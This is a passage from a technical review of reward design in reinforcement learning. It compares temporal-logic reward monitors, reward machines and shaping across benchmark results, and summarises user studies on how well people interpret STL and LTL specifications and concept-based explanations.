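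HPRS does not fully match the theory of potential-based shaping because its shaping term, Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), omits the discount factor, although the SAC agents used a discount of 0.99. The omission adds 0.01 × Ψ(s′) to the reward at every step, so comfort becomes part of what the agent maximises. Adding the comfort requirements raised the share of steps with smooth control from 32% to 70% and lowered the share at or above the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. Incomplete training could have had a similar effect.

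### Reward monitors in twelve environments

Adalat and Belardinelli compared three rewards in twelve environments. The first was a hand-made reward, usually the one supplied with the environment. The other two came from their quantitative monitor and from a Boolean monitor, which gives a reward only when its formula is true.

They trained agents on six small grids with tabular Q-learning, using 500 runs of 2,000 episodes for each reward. On the other six environments they used PPO, with ten runs of 500,000 or a million steps. All three rewards had the same default algorithm settings. A separate function scored task completion from 0 to 1 at the end of each training episode. The averages, in per cent, were:

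| Environment | Hand-made | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
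| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The hand-made reward had the highest average in nine environments, and the quantitative monitor came first in Mountain Car and Sokoban. In Frozen Lake, the Boolean monitor came first and the quantitative monitor tied with the hand-made reward. That result contradicts the paper's summary that the quantitative monitor always did at least as well as the Boolean one. Both monitors used true-or-false labels in Frozen Lake, so measuring degrees of satisfaction can't explain the gap between them.

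These averages cover the whole of training, so they mix learning speed with final skill. An agent that fails for the first half of training and then succeeds every time averages 50%, which is lower than the average of an agent that stays at 60% throughout, even though the first agent ends up with the better policy. Adalat and Belardinelli also recorded when each agent's rewards settled, but agents can settle on a poor policy. In Island Navigation, rewards settled after 71 episodes with the Boolean monitor and 1,302 with the hand-made reward, but the hand-made reward led to much higher completion.

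The completion measure reuses labels from the quantitative monitor in Cartpole, Mountain Car, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker. In Cartpole, for example, it is the average of the monitor's "balanced" and "close to the goal position" labels. This should favour the monitor, yet the hand-made reward performed best in three of these four environments.

The exception, Mountain Car, is weak evidence for the monitor. The score there is the car's final position, scaled from 0 at the left edge of the track (−1.2) to 1 at the flag (0.5). The valley floor is at about −0.52, so a car that ends every episode there scores 39.8%, the same as the hand-made reward's average. The monitor's 42.3% could come from reaching the flag in about one episode in 25. The monitor's formula also rewarded speed towards the flag.

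In Sokoban, the agent must reach a goal without pushing a box somewhere it can't be moved back from. Both monitors had a condition about keeping the box away from walls, and both beat the hand-made reward by two or three points. Their advantage may therefore come from the content of that condition rather than the use of temporal logic.

Some of the hand-made rewards had an information advantage of their own. They used facts from the simulator that the monitors couldn't use, because Adalat and Belardinelli limited the monitors to the agent's observations and actions. In Bipedal Walker, for example, the observations don't include the robot's position, so the monitor rewarded an upright posture and a steady speed instead of progress along the course.

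The two monitors differed in more than how often they gave rewards. In Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, the quantitative monitor also rewarded upward speed and gave the target a weight of 50 instead of 10. In Pendulum, the Boolean label "upright" required the cosine of the angle to be exactly 1, which a moving pendulum almost never satisfies. Some tolerance in that label would have made the Boolean monitor a stronger competitor.

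### When memory helps

Memory helps in tasks like the coffee errand, but few of these experiments included such a task. Adalat and Belardinelli's formulas don't require events in a particular order, and the requirements in *HPRS* are only about reaching a state, staying in it or avoiding it. The results therefore provide little information about the tasks for which temporal logic is most useful.

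*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* reports more informative experiments, on a partial task and a full task. The partial task needs only four memory states: neither target visited, only the first visited, both visited in order, and the safety requirement broken. The full task also requires the agent to keep track of time, and even the agents that could see the signal's whole history did much worse on it.

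Those agents had all the information they needed, but they had to learn which parts mattered. The reward machine's memory list had already extracted the relevant parts. Training agents on the robustness score with the machine's memory as an extra input would help separate the benefit of this memory from the benefit of the machine's different reward.

### When frequent rewards help

Frequent rewards help most when an agent is unlikely to complete the task by chance. This may be why Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' reward machine helped on a large grid but not on a small one.

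*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) describes an extremely sparse reward. Before shaping, every run that fails to reach a final state of the task monitor gets a reward of minus infinity, so the agent can't tell a near miss from a run that achieved nothing. The shaped reward gives partial credit for completed subtasks and for progress towards the next one.

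Partial credit can also reward the wrong behaviour. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grid in which an agent has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Each of the two flags brings the automaton one stage closer to acceptance and earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, they compare two policies:

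- One collects the blue flag in 10 steps but runs out of time before reaching the orange one. Its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.
- The other takes 16 steps to reach the orange flag and four more to reach the blue one. Its return is 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34.

The policy that fails the task therefore has the higher return. A reward of 1 for completing the task would rank the two policies correctly, giving the failing policy a return of 0 and the other 0.14. Adding potential-based shaping to this reward would preserve the ranking.

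Kwon and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for each step without progress. With one choice of weights, a third policy, which walks straight into the yellow flag, then gets the highest return. It fails after five steps with a return of −0.69, while the other two policies get −1.15 and −1.33 because they collect penalties for longer.

The solution is to adjust the rewards during training. If the success rate is too low after a set number of episodes, the software increases the estimated distance to acceptance for every stage the agent hasn't got past, by 100 in the example. The first flag is still worth 1, but the second is now worth 101, so completing the task gives a return of about 13.9, which is clearly better than stopping halfway. In tests on several environments, this approach generally reached a better policy sooner than Q-learning for reward machines, CRM and HRM, all with potential-based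 shaping. All the methods compared track progress through the task with an automaton, so memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

### When a distance measure misleads

A dense reward often depends on distance, but the straight-line distance to a goal can be much shorter than the route. Suppose a wall separates the robot from an office two cells away, and the way round takes ten steps. If the reward falls as straight-line distance grows, the robot loses reward as soon as it starts the detour. A quantitative monitor for "eventually office" keeps the best score so far, so the detour doesn't lower the reward. But the reward doesn't rise until the robot is less than two cells from the office, so the robot gets no guidance for most of the route.

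Adalat and Belardinelli found that distance measures could encourage agents to explore unproductive areas near obstacles, and they used Boolean (true-or-false) labels in most of the grid environments. Measuring the shortest route around the obstacles would solve the problem in this case but requires a map. They also found that this measure did not make the quantitative monitor better than the Boolean one in Cliff Walking. They suggest that the small grid left little room for improvement and that high rewards near the dangerous cells still attracted the agent.

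An imperfect distance measure harms learning less when it is used in potential-based shaping. In Jiang and colleagues' grid experiment, for example, the distance-based potential still helped learning despite the added wall.

### Concept-based against temporal rewards

No published experiment appears to focus on comparing concept-based rewards with temporal ones. Das and colleagues compared their concept-based rewards with sparse and expert-written rewards, but not with rewards from a temporal formula.

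The weighted sum in *HPRS* comes closest to a concept-based reward, because its terms are features that people can name, such as staying near the centre of the track or steering gently. It beat truncated LTL on six of the eight tasks, lost on one and tied on the other. However, the weighted sum gave feedback at every step, while truncated LTL gave it only at the end of the episode, and no task depended on the order of events. The result may reflect how often the agents received rewards rather than the difference between concepts and formulas.

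A better experiment could use the coffee errand in the office gridworld, with one set of detectors for the places and the distances to them. It would compare three rewards:

- a weighted sum of concepts, such as being at the coffee machine and being close to the office;
- a reward machine that gives a reward only for the delivery;
- the same reward machine with potential-based shaping, using the same distances as the weighted sum.

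The researchers would train agents with each reward twice, once with the machine's state as an input and once without it. They would try the same number of settings for each reward, then train new agents with new random seeds. They would use the simulator's own record to determine whether each delivery succeeded, and report learning speed and final success separately. A second task that needs no memory, such as reaching the charger while avoiding an obstacle, would serve as a control.

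If agents with the weighted sum failed when they could not see the reward machine's state but matched the shaped reward machine when they could, the missing memory would explain the gap. If the weighted sum did well and only the unshaped machine learned slowly, reward frequency would be the important factor. If agents with the weighted sum could see the state and still failed, for example by repeatedly visiting the coffee machine, the reward itself would be the problem.

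## Whether people understand the specification

Apart from learning speed, a common argument for temporal logic is that people can understand a specification written in it. *FORM* (2025), which presents a method for learning reward machines, calls them "expressive and interpretable specifications". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation*, write robot tasks in LTL partly to "offer interpretability".

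People who call formal specifications interpretable usually reason that each symbol in a formula stands for something a person can name, that formulas are often short, and that anyone who knows the notation can put them into words. The weights in a neural network have none of these properties. But researchers have rarely tested whether people can interpret formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that called formal specifications interpretable. Three of the 25 cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none tested whether anyone besides the authors could interpret the specifications.

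### Four kinds of understanding

"Interpretable" can mean at least four things. Suppose a designer gives the corridor robot the rule that it must return to the charger within five steps of every delivery.

- Reading: a person can say in plain words what the formula requires.
- Foreseeing: a person can tell which runs the formula permits, including unusual ones. This rule permits a robot to wait at the charger for the whole episode.
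- Spotting errors: a person notices that some permitted behaviour is not what the designer wanted.
- Understanding the agent: a person can predict what an agent trained on the formula will do, and explain why.

Someone can read the rule correctly without realising that the robot may learn to stay idle. Understanding the agent also takes information that the formula doesn't contain. For example, a reader can't predict this behaviour without knowing that the robot's wheels sometimes slip. Even a clear reward can produce puzzling behaviour, as with the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

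### Judging whether a specification is safe

Siu and colleagues tested foreseeing and spotting errors together. They recruited 62 adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, each consisting of a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to bring a flag home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved.

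Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. For example, a specification that only keeps blue away from red is invalid, because blue could stand still and never fetch the flag. Participants chose from three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification, and invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

The specifications appeared in three formats:

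- the STL formula itself;
- English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented;
- a decision tree, with the conditions as its nodes.

Participants gave the correct answer in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

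The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Since the text spelled out every symbol in English, unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem. Formula length and nesting had no significant effect either, but all the formulas were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate. The correlation was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in participants' ranks. The 13 participants who called themselves familiar with the field were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability, and that experts in formal methods have little training in checking specifications in this way.

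### Does practice with examples help?

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's judgement through active learning, in which students work on a problem instead of only reading about it. Their 55 participants judged ten pairs of maps and STL formulas in a simpler game, where the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

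Participants in the active-learning groups had to draw example runs before they answered. Calling a specification valid required three runs that satisfied it and won, and calling it invalid required one run that satisfied it and lost. In one of these groups, software checked each run against the formula and rejected those that violated it. A control group answered without drawing anything.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
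|---|---|---|
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. With about 15 people per group, the difference between two averages is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The averages leave out eight people who met Hurley and colleagues' criteria for giving up on the task.

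Drawing runs may not have helped much partly because three winning runs don't show that every run wins. When a specification was faulty, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They had understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but had not found the run that led to a loss. One participant had a better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught, then checking whether it could also run out of time.

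Two of the earlier findings did not reappear. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so this experiment provides no clear evidence that people leaned towards approval. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

### Misreadings of LTL

These experiments measured how often people were wrong, but not what they misunderstood. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied this by asking people to describe LTL formulas in English, to write formulas for English sentences, and to judge whether a given trace satisfies a formula. After a first round to develop the questions, they tested two groups of students from a logic course and a group of researchers who had used LTL before. The error rates for translation were:

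| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group, so a designer who can explain other people's formulas may still write a wrong one.

One of the sentences said that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. In the corridor, the equivalent task is to visit the coffee machine exactly once. A tempting translation is

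F(coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee),

which looks like "eventually the robot visits the coffee machine, and after that it never returns". Suppose the robot is at the machine at steps 3, 5 and 7 and then leaves for good. At step 3, the condition in brackets is false, because the robot comes back at step 5. But "eventually" can refer to any step, and at step 7 the condition is true. Three visits therefore satisfy the formula. The mistake is to read "eventually" as "the first time that". The correct formula rules out earlier visits:

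¬coffee U (coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee).

Fifteen students and several researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. An agent rewarded for satisfying the first formula could visit the machine any number of times, as long as it eventually stopped.

The most common error when people wrote formulas was leaving out an "always". In the corridor, this would turn G(coffee → F office), which requires the robot to go to the office after every visit to the coffee machine, into coffee → F office. The shorter formula requires this only if the robot is at the coffee machine at the first step. Since the robot starts at the charger, every run satisfies the formula, and an agent would get the same reward whatever it did.

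Students also misunderstood "until". Many described "φ until ψ" as if ψ never had to happen, which is what weak until means. Others thought that φ has to stop being true when ψ becomes true.

Finite traces cause additional difficulties. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports a survey on LTLf of 24 people, mostly researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. They got 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their descriptions wrong. They also wrongly answered 21% of the questions about whether an LTL equation, such as "not next φ" = "next not φ", still holds in LTLf. The symposium set aside only 15 minutes for the survey, so the researchers there might have done better with more time.

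In both surveys, people worked without software that could check what their formulas meant. Such software doesn't catch every mistake, because it only compares a formula with something else, such as a model of the system, and the model may contain the same error.

### Showing people runs instead of formulas

Since people often miss the unusual runs, a program could look for them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that displays what a formula means and generates examples, so that the user can compare them with the intended meaning and revise the formula. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and, judging from their own experience rather than a test, found it useful even though they had a background in logic.

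Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find informative examples, because a run that barely satisfies an STL formula may be a borderline case that a person ought to see. This would not catch every error. Under the STL version of the rule about returning to the charger, a robot that delivers coffee and returns in time scores 0.5, while one that never leaves the charger scores 2.5, so a search for the lowest passing scores would miss the idle robot.

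*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets people choose a formula without reading any. It starts with several candidate formulas for an English sentence, which a language model could supply, and can add variants that contain known misconceptions. The software generates a trace that satisfies one candidate but not another, and the person says whether the trace matches what they want. This repeats until one candidate is left.

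For the task of visiting the coffee machine exactly once, the software could show a person a run with visits at steps 3, 5 and 7. If they say the run is wrong, that rules out the formula F(coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee), which allows this run, even if they don't know what F means.

Prasad and colleagues tried the method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, using answers from the earlier surveys as candidate formulas. The median number of traces a person had to classify, which measures effort rather than accuracy, was 13 with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three. The method depends on having the right formula among the candidates. If the person's answers rule out all of them, the software reports a problem.

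### Concepts and human players

The evidence on concepts comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Das and colleagues tested whether their concept-based explanations of an agent's moves made people better at Connect 4 and Lunar Lander. The participants, all novices, played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play, and then played three more scored games. Das and colleagues didn't tell the participants that the expert was a trained agent.

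The groups differed in what they read about the expert's moves. Each group had 15 people, for a total of 75 in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander. The table gives the average change in participants' scores after they watched the expert. The two games use different scales.

| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move and its estimated value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
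| Correct concepts | 0.26 | not tested |
| Concepts retrieved by the model | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered | not tested | 0.03 |
| Retrieved concepts, grouped over time | not tested | 0.10 |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered and grouped | not tested | 0.16 |

In Connect 4, players who read the retrieved concepts improved significantly more than those who read no explanation, the move alone, or the move and its value. The players who read retrieved concepts did about as well as those who read the correct concepts, even though the model sometimes retrieves the wrong ones.

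In Lunar Lander, the same kind of explanation had no significant benefit. The lander acts many times a second, and a concept such as "decreases speed" applies to almost every step, so the explanations were long and repetitive. Filtering kept only the concepts that mattered at that moment, such as the lander's tilt when it had to be corrected. Grouping combined repeated explanations into one, such as that the expert would alternate between the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. Players who read explanations that were both filtered and grouped improved significantly more than those who read no explanations or the original step-by-step ones.

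A grouped explanation describes a stretch of behaviour instead of a single step. The Lunar Lander result therefore suggests that people can benefit from descriptions of temporally extended behaviour, at least when the descriptions are in plain English and leave out irrelevant details.

The study provides much less evidence about whether people understand rewards, because the participants never saw a reward function and did not have to predict what an agent trained on one would do. Their score was the average reward per move, calculated with the function that Das and colleagues had used to train their agents. In Connect 4, this function rewards centre dominance and blocking, which are also concepts in the explanations. A player could therefore raise the score by following the explanations without winning more games.

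Participants in every group tended to believe they had improved, even in groups whose average score fell. This, like the experts' confidence in Siu and colleagues' study, is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well they understand something.

### Hand-made per-state rewards

None of these experiments tested whether people understand per-state rewards, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with those for STL. The corridor example shows why reading such a reward can be much easier than predicting its effects. The reward "1 for each arrival at the coffee machine and 1 for arriving at the office, which ends the episode" is easy to read. But to predict that the robot will shuttle between cells 0 and 1, the reader has to think of that behaviour and then compare its discounted return with that of the errand.

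Expert designers have made this kind of mistake, as with the bicycle that rode in circles and the skier that stopped between the flags. They had chosen the rewards themselves, so they had trouble foreseeing the behaviour, not reading the numbers. But such cases don't show how often designers go wrong, because they don't include a count of the rewards that worked at the first attempt.

### Why the results can't be ranked

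The two STL experiments do not show that active learning or better teaching raised accuracy from 45% to 65%. Hurley and colleagues' control group scored 62%, and their participants chose between two answers instead of three, which makes guessing more successful. If people guessed evenly whenever they didn't know the answer, 45% with three options would mean that they knew about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two options would mean that they knew 30%. This correction is rough, because the participants in the first study did not guess evenly. The two studies also used different games, maps and formulas.

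Accuracy also depends heavily on the question. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students learning Z, another specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. A test of symbols alone would have made Z look much easier to understand. Similarly, the surveys of LTL mostly tested reading and writing, while the STL experiments required people to consider every run that a formula permits.

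The concept studies measured how much people's play improved rather than their accuracy, and an improvement of 0.22 points per move in Connect 4 can't be converted into a percentage of specifications understood. Participants in these studies also saw explanations of specific moves by a trained agent, whereas those in the STL experiments had to imagine the moves.

A fair comparison would specify the same task in different forms. For the coffee errand, one group could see the formula, another a weighted sum of concepts, and a third a table of per-state rewards with the coffee bit included in the state. Each form would have a correct version and several faulty ones. Every participant would say what behaviour the specification rewards, which of several runs would earn the most reward, and whether the specification has a fault. They would then predict what a trained robot will do from a new starting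 position, before watching it.
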